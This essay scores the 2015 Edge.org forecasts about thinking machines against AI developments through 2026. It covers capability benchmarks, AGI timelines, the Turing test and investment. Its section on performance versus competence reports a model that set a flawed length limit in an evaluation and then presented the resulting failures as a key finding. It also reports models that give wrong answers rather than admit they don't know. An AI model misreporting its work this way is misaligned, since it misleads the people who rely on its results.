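# Edge.org's 2015 Question "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?": The Forecasts Checked Against Events to 2026

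## What did Edge ask in 2015, and how can the answers be checked?

Edge.org is a website on science and ideas that the New York literary agent John Brockman started in 1997. It continued the Reality Club, a group of thinkers who, as Brockman recalled in Edge (2018), met from 1981 to 1996 to challenge one another's work. Each year Brockman asked his contacts one question and posted all the answers together. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, a regular contributor, dates the series from 1998 to 2018, when Brockman announced that he had run out of questions.

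Edge's question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" The answers went online that January, and Harper Perennial published them as a book in October. Many contributors forecast what artificial intelligence could do, how soon, and with what effects. The nearly twelve years from then to December 2026 are long enough to settle some of those forecasts.

In his prompt for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman wrote that philosophers in the 1980s had argued over whether computers could "really" think, but people were now asking how to deal with AIs that, on many accounts, already existed. Among those asking, he named Nick Bostrom, Martin Rees and Stephen Hawking. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had written about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field. Rees, an astronomer, was the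 source of the phrase "Our Final Hour". Hawking had recently made headlines by warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Brockman also asked whether AIs would expect civil rights, whether they would have feelings, and what government they would choose for us. He asked contributors to leave out science fiction and Alan Turing.

Nothing in the prompt asked for a date or a probability, and few of the authors volunteered one.

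Most contributors were physicists, psychologists, philosophers, journalists and artists, and a minority built AI for a living. Freeman Dyson, Brian Eno and Steven Pinker wrote responses, as did the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google already owned. Edge counts 186 responses, totalling about 131,500 words. Four of them have two or three authors, so 191 people wrote the 186 responses. The list of names has 192 because it ends with Katinka Matson, the artist who illustrated the page. The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015), by Maria Popova, herself a contributor, also gives 192, probably from that list. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* gives 182 near the top and 186 in the last line, and some of the notices that Edge collected give 175, 180 or "nearly 200".

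The book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, has 186 essays, the same number as the website, but in a different order and under new titles. Some of those titles are more forceful than the essays, so a title alone is weak evidence of what its author forecast.

### AI in January 2015

The advances behind the question came from deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. They were most visible in an annual contest in labelling photographs. A program made five guesses for each picture and failed if none matched the correct label. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won, and to 6.7% in 2014. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), two people who had trained themselves on the categories had error rates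 of 5.1% and 12.0%. The best program had therefore beaten one of them and come close to the other by the time the Edge contributors wrote their answers. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94%, lower than either person's, but cautioned that a result on one dataset did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

Language was much further behind. Programs had become good at recognising speech but could do little with it. The columnist John Naughton complained in his essay that his dictation software had turned "Bruno Latour" into "Banana till". Phone assistants relied on stock phrases. Some years later, *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* found that Siri still answered that it did not understand when a user described dreading an exam. There were no large language models, which are neural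 networks that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. There were also no agents in today's sense, meaning AI systems that work on a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or using websites.

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, held the first large meeting on the safety of advanced AI. Researchers, economists and lawyers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists one session on how and when people might create human-level AI (often "AGI"), a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. It lists another on the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. Seven of the eleven members of the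 scientific organising committee and several of the speakers also wrote for Edge that month. They had just spent a weekend talking to each other, so agreement among their essays is weaker evidence than it looks.

An open letter followed on 11 January. It had just over 70 signers at the start, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and 11,251 in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signers called the benefits of AI potentially huge and asked for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want. Researchers now call this problem alignment, and several of the Edge essays call it "value alignment" or "value loading". On 15 January Elon Musk, who had attended and signed, gave $10 million for such research, as Stop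 Killer Robots reported.

The physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained in his Edge essay that journalists had described this mild letter as "apocalyptic" within a day. He also wrote that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds above 50% that machines would reach human level on all cognitive tasks "during our lifetime". The meeting was closed to the press, and its rules barred participants from sharing one another's statements without permission, so readers had to rely on Tegmark's summary.

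### From an essay to a claim

Very few of the essays contain a sentence that anyone could score as written. A checkable claim needs an ability or event, a standard for telling whether it has arrived, and a time. Naughton came close to making one. He wanted to ask his computer whether Robert Nozick's theory of the state is really a case of network effects, and to get an answer about as good as an average graduate student's. This gives a task and a standard, but on timing he wrote only that the moment was "still a long way off". Checking an essay also requires working out how confident its author was, because "might" and "will" should be judged differently if the event doesn't happen.

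Forecasts with dates and numbers should be the easiest to judge, provided the predicted event is clearly defined. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre was one of the few contributors to put odds on AI. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, also gave a number, but his prediction was vague. The Marginalian quotes him as almost 100% certain that people would manufacture an "alien intelligence" within 200 years. He also held that the AIs of 2015 already thought in ways unlike ours, so a generous reader could have considered the forecast already fulfilled when he made it.

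In the book, the Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli predicted that self-aware AI will not arrive within 1,000 years. Evolution needed about two billion years and much of the Earth's biomass to get from complex cells to human thought. He estimated that evolution in silicon might run a hundred or a thousand times faster, which would still take something like a million years. The forecast is hard to check partly because the deadline is so distant, but mostly because there is no agreed test for self-awareness, so even a reader in the year 3015 may be unable to judge it. It is easier to examine the assumption the forecast depends on, that engineers cannot build such a mind directly and must wait for it to evolve.

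Forecasts with no date are far more common. The psychologist Gary Marcus, for example, claimed that machines won't be thinking "anytime soon", and Freeman Dyson doubted that thinking machines were likely in "the foreseeable future". Sometimes the essay gives a rough length by comparing the wait to a generation or a career. Where it doesn't, the fair course is to choose one reading of "soon", state it, and apply it to optimists and pessimists alike. People would disagree about whether a wait of eleven years counts as soon.

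Claims of impossibility have to be checked differently, because a single counterexample refutes them but no number of failures can prove them. The artist James Croak wrote that creativity is something "a machine cannot do", and that machines can duplicate but not initiate. Even if every program since 2015 had produced only copies, that would not have proved his claim. It also matters whether a claim rules out a performance, which others can observe, or an inner state behind it, which they cannot.

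Other authors made conditional forecasts about what would happen if a certain kind of machine were built. The AI researcher Joscha Bach argued that once generally intelligent machines become feasible, every large corporation, government and organisation will have to build and use them or face extinction. Nobody can check this prediction until such machines are feasible, and in 2026 people still disagree about whether they are. Much of the writing about danger is also conditional, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against an author who predicted one only for machines smarter than people.

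Lastly, some statements sound like predictions, but no event could decide them. The clearest example comes from Raphael Bousso, a physicist at Berkeley. He assumed that we are typical, meaning that each of us should reason as if drawn at random from all the intelligent beings in our group who will ever live. Someone drawn at random from all humans has a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1% of them. If humanity lasts for many millions of years, or a much larger civilisation of thinking machines replaces it, then people alive today are among the very first intelligent observers on Earth, which is very improbable on his assumption. Bousso concluded that both futures are extremely unlikely, and that humanity will probably die out within the next million years, from AI or from something else.

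This kind of estimate assumes that the present is a random moment in a species' whole span. If the species has existed for *T* years, its chance of lasting at least another *Y* years is then *T* / (*T* + *Y*). *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so by this formula its chance of lasting another million years is 0.3 / 1.3, or roughly 23%.

Bousso admitted that people ten thousand years ago would have drawn a false conclusion from the same reasoning. He defended it as a bet that 99.9% of all humans who ever live would win. But that defence also makes the argument untestable. If humanity is thriving in a billion years, Bousso will have lost the bet, but it may still have been a good one, since somebody was always going to lose it. If humanity dies out next century, that will support every other theory of doom just as much. The disagreement is over the premise that people may treat themselves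 as a random draw, and over which group they are drawn from. For instance, counting running AI systems among the observers changes the result a great deal, and no observation will settle whether to count them.

### The five verdicts

These are the possible outcomes for a claim, judged on what had happened by December 2026.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | What the author forecast has happened, on the author's own definition and within any date the author gave. |
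| Partly borne out | One stated part has happened and another has not, or the thing has arrived in a clearly weaker form. |
| Contradicted | A machine has done what the author ruled out, or the date has passed without the event. |
| Still open | Events could decide the claim but have not yet done so. |
| Not testable | No observable event would decide it, usually because it turns on a definition or on inner experience. |

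A claim that something is impossible can never be rated "borne out"; at best, it stays open. A conditional claim stays open until its condition is met. The same rules apply to worried and unworried authors, so a confident statement that AI will never threaten anyone needs as much support from events as a confident statement that it will.

### Limits of the exercise

Brockman invited the contributors, so the share of sceptics among them can't be used to estimate the share among AI researchers in 2015, let alone among the public. The astrophysicist Mario Livio, in a piece that Edge collected, wrote that the question goes out to about 200 thinkers every year, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik disclosed that Brockman was her literary agent.

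Rob Bensinger made an earlier selection from the collection, *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. He picked out the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers and excerpted what they wrote about the motives of AI systems and the likely outcomes. The selection is still a good introduction, but it is slanted toward MIRI, since three of the 32 essays are by its advisers and a fourth is by one of its researchers. Bensinger also noted that computer professionals are not uniquely qualified to predict AI, and that psychologists, economists and others have relevant knowledge.

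A harder problem is that many authors took the question to be about the word "thinking", so two of them could agree on everything a machine will do and still give Brockman opposite answers. The philosopher Hans Halvorson suspected that computers already think, by any reasonable definition. The psychologist Matthew Lieberman said that it depends on the definition. If thinking is turning inputs into useful outputs, then Pascal's calculator of 1642 could think, and so can a kidney. If it is the experience of having a thought, he was not confident that machines would ever have that experience.

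People looking back also tend to pick out vivid misses. "Banana till" is easier to remember and laugh at than a dull, correct sentence about growing investment. Anyone who searches 186 essays for quotable errors will find plenty, especially if they drop hedges such as Dyson's statement that he was often wrong or Dobelli's that he might be. A partial remedy is to judge each essay more by its main claim than by its most quotable line, keep the author's qualifications, and look as hard for correct forecasts as for wrong ones.

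## What did the essays say machines could not do, and can they do it now?

Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, gave the most checkable list, with four things that no machine could yet do. Marcus wrote that no machine could read everything on the Web about war and plot a decent campaign, or work out how to pass a freshman composition class or an eighth-grade science exam. Translation engines also could not answer simple questions about the text they had just translated.

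Marcus saw no barrier in principle to machines doing these things ("carbon isn't magical"). He offered the list as evidence that machines were less capable than the hype suggested, and it was accurate in January 2015. Ten years seems a fair reading of "anytime soon", so the table treats each item as a prediction that the task was still more than ten years away.

| Task | First clear success | Verdict |
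|---|---|---|
| Pass an eighth-grade science exam | September 2019, on part of the exam | Contradicted |
| Pass freshman composition | Around the end of 2022 | Contradicted |
| Answer questions about a text it has just translated | Around the end of 2022 | Contradicted |
| Plan a military campaign from the Web | None that settles it | Still open |

The science exam has the best evidence. Project Aristo began in 2014 to answer grade-school science questions. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports that Aristo scored above 90% on New York's Grade 8 exam and above 83% on the Grade 12 exam. Both figures cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Marcus had also asked for an "open-ended" system, but Aristo's builders had spent years on this one task. General-purpose chatbots that could read diagrams overcame both limitations before his ten years were up.

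Composition is harder to date because it has no common exam. The usual marker is the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and college teachers began finding its essays among their students' work. Fooling a reader is a weak test on its own. Maximilian Schich, who taught arts and technology at the University of Texas at Dallas, noted in his Edge essay that machines were already writing computer science papers that conferences accepted. But a large language model can also argue an assigned thesis on an unfamiliar topic, which is roughly what the course requires.

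The translation engines of 2015 only translated sentences from one language into another. A large language model can use the same network to translate a text and answer questions about it, because each word it produces depends on everything earlier in the conversation.

A fair test of the remaining task, planning a military campaign, would need officers to judge a model's plans blind against those of other officers. Even then, a plan that looks good on paper can fail in the field. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. That result is a poor substitute for such a test because the game, unlike war, has fixed rules and a clear score.

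John Naughton's question about Nozick and network effects is easier to judge. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined people without a government hiring protection agencies until one agency dominates each territory. A decent answer would say that the comparison with network effects is partly right. The biggest agency is worth more to each client because others have joined it, as with a telephone network. But Nozick's argument also depends on the agencies fighting or accepting arbitration, and on a moral argument about compensating people whom the dominant agency stops from enforcing their own rights. A chatbot can now give this answer in seconds.

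Naughton also said he would know a personal assistant was good enough when it could invent plausible excuses for getting him out of things. Chatbots have been able to do this for some time. OpenAI now advertises its GPT-6 Astra model for filling in online forms, organising a calendar and drafting summaries in the user's email. If "still a long way off" is read as at least ten years, events have contradicted him.

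### Marcus's bet on the brain

Marcus also predicted that AI would arrive when people understood what evolution had built into the human brain. He meant the innate assumptions that let a child make sense of the world from very little evidence. He rejected bigger and faster machines, better learning algorithms and more data as routes to AI.

So far the progress has come from the routes he rejected. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much each one contributed. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. These were small training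 runs, so the ratio may differ for commercial systems. But the improvements were things like better-filtered text, network designs and training schedules, which engineers could make without a theory of what evolution put in the brain.

Strictly, the bet is still open, since it concerns what will finally "solve" AI, and people disagree about whether AI has been solved. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". But one of Marcus's supporting claims has clearly failed. He wrote that big data was not bringing machines appreciably closer to processing natural language, and data on a huge scale then made it possible.

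Marcus has not conceded. In a 2025 newsletter essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that the leading models had improved by combining neural networks with symbolic tools such as code interpreters, as he had long recommended. He has a point about the tools, but engineers added them because they worked, not by discovering what evolution did and copying it.

### Novels, originality and the Turing test

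Michael Vassar, a co-founder of the medical research company MetaMed, thought software was unlikely to match people "any time soon" at writing a novel, seducing a lover or building a company. Programs could produce novel-length prose well before January 2025, but Vassar's standard was matching people, and no machine-written novel had won much recognition from readers or critics by then. His forecast about novels looks more right than wrong, but the evidence is thin.

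James Croak ruled out machine creativity altogether. He wrote that a machine could hold a database of what people had done in the past but could not "free associate" the irrational influences that shape a human mind. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford called originality the really hard part of being smart. He said it was "utterly undemonstrated" in AIs and thought that perhaps no amount of clever programming would produce it.

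Mathematics is the cleanest test, because nobody can copy the proof of an open problem from a database. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer had checked line by line. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as finding exact solutions to some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). OpenAI also proved L = BPL, which means randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory.

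Events contradict Croak's claim that machines can duplicate but not initiate. As an artist, he might answer that a proof is not a work of art and that he was writing about "the production of meaning". That claim is narrower and probably untestable, because it depends on what goes on inside the maker.

Benford wrote that AI's future would look clearer "a decade or two ahead", and that people could then think about a machine able to reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. No machine has done that, but Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, so the ambition no longer looks absurd. Those solutions contradict Benford's doubt about whether programs could ever be original, and they support his guess about when such a machine would become worth thinking about.

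He also said engineers still had trouble with the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and must say which is which. That trouble lasted about ten more years. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two randomised experiments with separate groups of participants. Each participant chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human.

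| System | How often participants picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instruction | 56% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

A machine that judges cannot tell from a person would score 50%. LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from that. GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. ELIZA, a far simpler program, scored about as low as GPT-4o. Evidently success on the test depends on a convincing manner at least as much as on ability, and five minutes is a short test.

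Benjamin Bergen, one of the two experimenters, had also written for Edge in 2015. He thought whether to call what machines do "thinking" was "merely a matter of semantics", and was more interested in which decisions people were handing over to them.

### Does a high score show competence?

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) argued that people overestimated machines because they saw a machine perform well and assumed it had the competence that a person performing that well would have. We can safely assume that someone who describes a photograph as "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby and knows roughly how to pick it up. The image-labelling programs of the day had only the label, and a grotesque collage of baby parts could have fooled them. Chess programs could beat any human but could not say why a move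 was good, or even that they were playing a game.

The argument has held up much better than those examples, which are now out of date. A chatbot can explain what chess is and say where the baby is sitting in a photograph.

The best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about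 the models it was testing.

The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A human mathematician who scored that high would very likely have spotted the mistake.

Models show a similar gap in how they handle questions they can't answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often, among those a model fails to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). People who know a subject well usually have some sense of where their knowledge stops, and several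 leading models lack it. The low Gemini rates suggest that this can be fixed.

Brooks was right in his central argument that a machine's score on one task is poor evidence that it has the other abilities a person with that score would have. But it is unclear how long the gap will last. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong et al., 2026), which reports Epoch's next round in November, again found that no model met the employee standard. However, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, up from its predecessor's 65% a month before. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. According to the paper, Epoch now partly automates that step.

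### Is there a master algorithm?

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby attributed the narrowness of machine abilities to an "iron law of intelligence," which holds that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He concluded that there could be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence would not simply appear once computers had enough transistors. Engineers, he argued, would have to do what evolution did and bundle together many "idiot savants," each skilled in its own domain.

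Part of this is mathematically true. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. But the problems people care about are a small, orderly subset of these, and a single method could do well on most of them. Tooby's argument depends on ruling this out, and he gave no strong reason to do so.

Large language models are evidence against his view. Engineers train one network by one general procedure, and it learns to write essays, translate, program and do mathematics. If getting better in one field regularly made a model worse in another, the best mathematical models should be poor programmers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares ability in the two fields on a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software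 engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. GPT-6 Astra is therefore strong in both fields, since it trails the leader in software engineering by only three points.

Tooby's iron law is partly borne out. He was right that unevenness would persist, as the Epoch work test and the wrong guesses show. Many current models also use a "mixture of experts" design, which could count in his favor because it sends each piece of text through only some of many smaller sub-networks. But the same training procedure shapes all of those sub-networks, whereas he expected engineers to design them one domain at a time.

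### Old algorithms on faster computers?

Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, explained the whole boom by saying that tomorrow's thinking machines would be "old algorithms running on faster computers". His main example was backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. The method predates the 1980s, when it got its name. Kosko called it ordinary statistics, a way of climbing the nearest hill of probability.

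Kosko was right about the old algorithm, since engineers still train large language models with backpropagation in 2026, but he was less right that faster computers would account for the rest. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The Patel and Han experiment also suggests that faster computers don't account for the rest, though in it data contributed more than algorithms.

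Another sign is the arrival in September 2024 of "reasoning" models, which engineers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the top score on Epoch AI's capability scale has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Some of the gain comes from the extra computing that long answers use, and that part supports Kosko's argument.

OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, before any further training, predict text they have not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Chips did not start improving seven times faster, but OpenAI may have spent far more on computing, and the figures alone cannot rule that out.

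Kosko's forecast is partly borne out. His best defence is that the two causes, faster computers and new algorithms, are hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms give little or no benefit in small training runs but a large one in big runs. Some of them would have been useless without the faster computers. Kaplan himself still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Brooks gave the better summary at the time, writing that deep learning relied on massive computing and large data sets but also, critically, on "new scientific innovations".

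### What scores cannot settle

W. Tecumseh Fitch, a biologist at the University of Vienna, made an argument that no test result can refute. Living cells rearrange their own molecules in response to events. An amoeba changes shape to engulf a bacterium, and a neuron grows new branches in response to the activity around it. Fitch calls this capacity "nano-intentionality". It creates a loop in which the world changes the brain's physical structure, and the changed structure governs what the animal does next. Fitch concluded that a silicon chip cannot have such a loop because it is rigid. He therefore held that the symbols inside a computer are not about anything until a human interprets them, and that any intelligence an AI has comes solely from its makers.

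Fitch was right that chips do not grow branches. But training changes the numbers in a computer's memory, which are stored as physical charges and determine what the machine does next. An agent that runs some code, reads the error message and tries something else also has a working feedback loop. Fitch still needs to explain why a change of shape can carry meaning when a change of charge cannot. He showed that the two differ, but admitted that the significance of the difference was open to debate.

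Fitch's claim about the makers is not testable, because he could say of anything a machine produces that it is only a string of marks until a person reads it. He could say this even of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which nobody at OpenAI knew how to prove before the company's AI did. If an engineer built a computer out of self-altering matter and it gave exactly the same answers as an ordinary one, no exam would tell them apart, even though on Fitch's theory only the new machine could mean what it said.

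## What did the essays forecast about timelines, jobs and the law, and what happened?

Anthony Aguirre (2015) made the clearest dated forecast in *The Odds On AI*, putting the chance of AGI at about 1% within ten years and about 10% within thirty. He acknowledged that these odds were unusually low. By AGI he meant a machine that "can formulate abstract concepts based on experience, reason and plan using those concepts", and then act on the results. The ten-year period ended in January 2025.

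On a loose reading of the definition, AGI had arrived by then. The best chatbots could learn a new concept from a few examples, reason with it, make a plan and carry out part of the plan by running code. The definition doesn't specify how well a machine must do any of this.

On a strict reading, it has to do these things about as well as a capable person, and keep learning from experience. The systems of January 2025 fell short. They learned almost everything in training, kept little from one conversation to the next and often went wrong partway through long tasks. In March 2025 Aguirre's *At the threshold* listed abstraction, planning and agency among the abilities in which AI was still below human experts. A system can have an ability and still be worse at it than an expert, so the loose reading is defensible. But the strict reading is better, because Aguirre also wrote about AGI as something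 still to come, and an author's own later judgement should count for a lot.

A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better.

| Chance given to AGI by January 2025 | Score if it had not arrived | Score if it had |
|---|---|---|
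| 1% (Aguirre) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 20% (for comparison) | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Aguirre beats the forecaster who said 20% by only about 0.04 on the strict reading, but loses by 0.34 on the loose one. The break-even probability is 10.5%, halfway between the two forecasts, so a reader who gives the loose reading even an 11% chance of being right should expect the 20% forecaster to score better.

Neither score shows whether Aguirre is well calibrated, meaning that events he calls 1% likely happen about 1% of the time. Checking that would take hundreds of forecasts. The chance that AGI would not arrive in time was 99% if his 1% figure was right and 80% if the right figure was 20%, so the result favours 1% over 20% by a factor of only 1.24. Aguirre knows this problem well, since later in 2015 he co-founded Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts.

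He suspected that matching human intelligence would take not much less computation than evolution had used to produce it, so AGI would be out of reach for many decades. He then multiplied the chance that this analysis was wrong by the kind of probability that AI experts gave. For example, if the experts gave 5% for ten years and 50% for thirty, a 20% chance of being wrong gives his figures of 1% and 10%.

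Aguirre's analysis now looks wrong. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated that nervous systems performed around 10^41 operations over the whole of evolution. Most of 2026's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a number a million billion times smaller, and they can do far more than Aguirre's argument would have led anyone to expect with that much computation.

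Aguirre has changed his mind. In *At the threshold* he called the path to AGI "shockingly short and predictable", and gave a 95% chance that planning would reach human level through larger models or techniques already known. He now runs the Future of Life Institute. The notes to *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, the institute's podcast about the same work, describe AI companies as likely to reach AGI soon, "possibly within years". His ten-year forecast held on the strict reading. The thirty-year one runs until January 2045, though he presumably would not give 10% today.

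### Decades, generations and lifetimes

In their Edge essay, DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, disputed the predictions some people had begun to make that human-level AI might be close, though they had more reason than most to talk up progress. They wrote that it would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plentiful computing power and ideas from machine learning and neuroscience.

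DeepMind's founders were right that human-level AI was not "around the corner", if that means within ten years and human-level AI is strictly defined. They also forecast that it was a generation away, which usually means twenty to thirty years, so that part remains open until at least 2035. Two of the founders have since given earlier dates. Hassabis said in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, which means 2028 to 2030. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He had already given 2028 as a central estimate on his blog in 2011, so the "generation" in the joint essay may have been a compromise.

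Athena Vouloumanos, a psychologist at New York University who studies infants, thought that machines that think like humans were "probably many decades away", because nobody yet understood how a two-year-old thinks, or even a two-day-old. Many decades means at least three, so her forecast is also still open. Her reasoning has the same weakness as Marcus's bet on the brain. But she specified thinking "like humans", and language models may not meet that description, because they learn from vastly more words than any child hears.

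Freeman Dyson did not expect thinking machines in the foreseeable future. He added only that if he was wrong, his thoughts on the question were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant. His forecast can't be tested because he didn't define thinking.

The better-than-even odds "during our lifetime" that Max Tegmark reported from Puerto Rico are not much bolder than these other forecasts, since a lifetime runs to about 2055 for a researcher who was forty in 2015. Somebody could have agreed with the researchers, the DeepMind founders and Vouloumanos at once. The essayists did not copy one another's forecasts, as Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, noted that contributors had not seen one another's answers before submitting their own.

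Several of these forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, but some serious thinkers still defend long timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

### Pinker on pace and motivation

Two claims in Steven Pinker's Edge essay have aged badly. He called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and thought there would probably never be the "sustained technological and economic motivation" needed to build a machine that could match the human mind.

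The first was doubtful even as a description of January 2015, when the error rate in the photograph-labelling contest had just fallen by three quarters in four years. Later results contradict it as a forecast. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2%, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes models that complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day.

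Pinker also remarked that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away", as it always had been. He was joking about other people's forecasts, but taken literally, the remark gives a range of 2030 to 2040, which could still prove roughly right.

Pinker supported his second claim by pointing out that inventing the car did not require duplicating the horse, and that a device that drives a car or predicts an epidemic doesn't need to attract a mate. He therefore expected companies to pay for useful tools but nobody to pay for a whole artificial mind. He did not foresee that general-purpose models would themselves become products. A company with one model that can write, program and answer customers doesn't have to build a separate tool for each job.

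Large sums then went into AI. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Nvidia, which makes the chips, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Aguirre estimated in 2025 that the companies' effort had already cost several times as much as the Apollo programme and tens of times as much as the Manhattan Project.

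Pinker's best remaining defence is that the motivation may not be "sustained". Earlier in 2026, 80,000 Hours put Anthropic's revenue growth at 8,400% a year. In the third quarter revenue grew about 47% over the previous quarter, or roughly 370% a year, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million. Much of the industry also runs on debt. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A crash is possible, but the motivation has already lasted for years, which contradicts Pinker's claim that it would probably never appear. If he meant only the motivation to build a copy of a person, including an interest in mates, he may still be right, but few of the people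 he was arguing with expected such a copy.

### Omohundro's fifty trillion dollars

Steve Omohundro, an AI scientist, drew the opposite conclusion from the same signs. He called 2014 a turning point because large corporations had put billions of dollars into AI and robotics, and he correctly predicted "dramatically increased investment soon".

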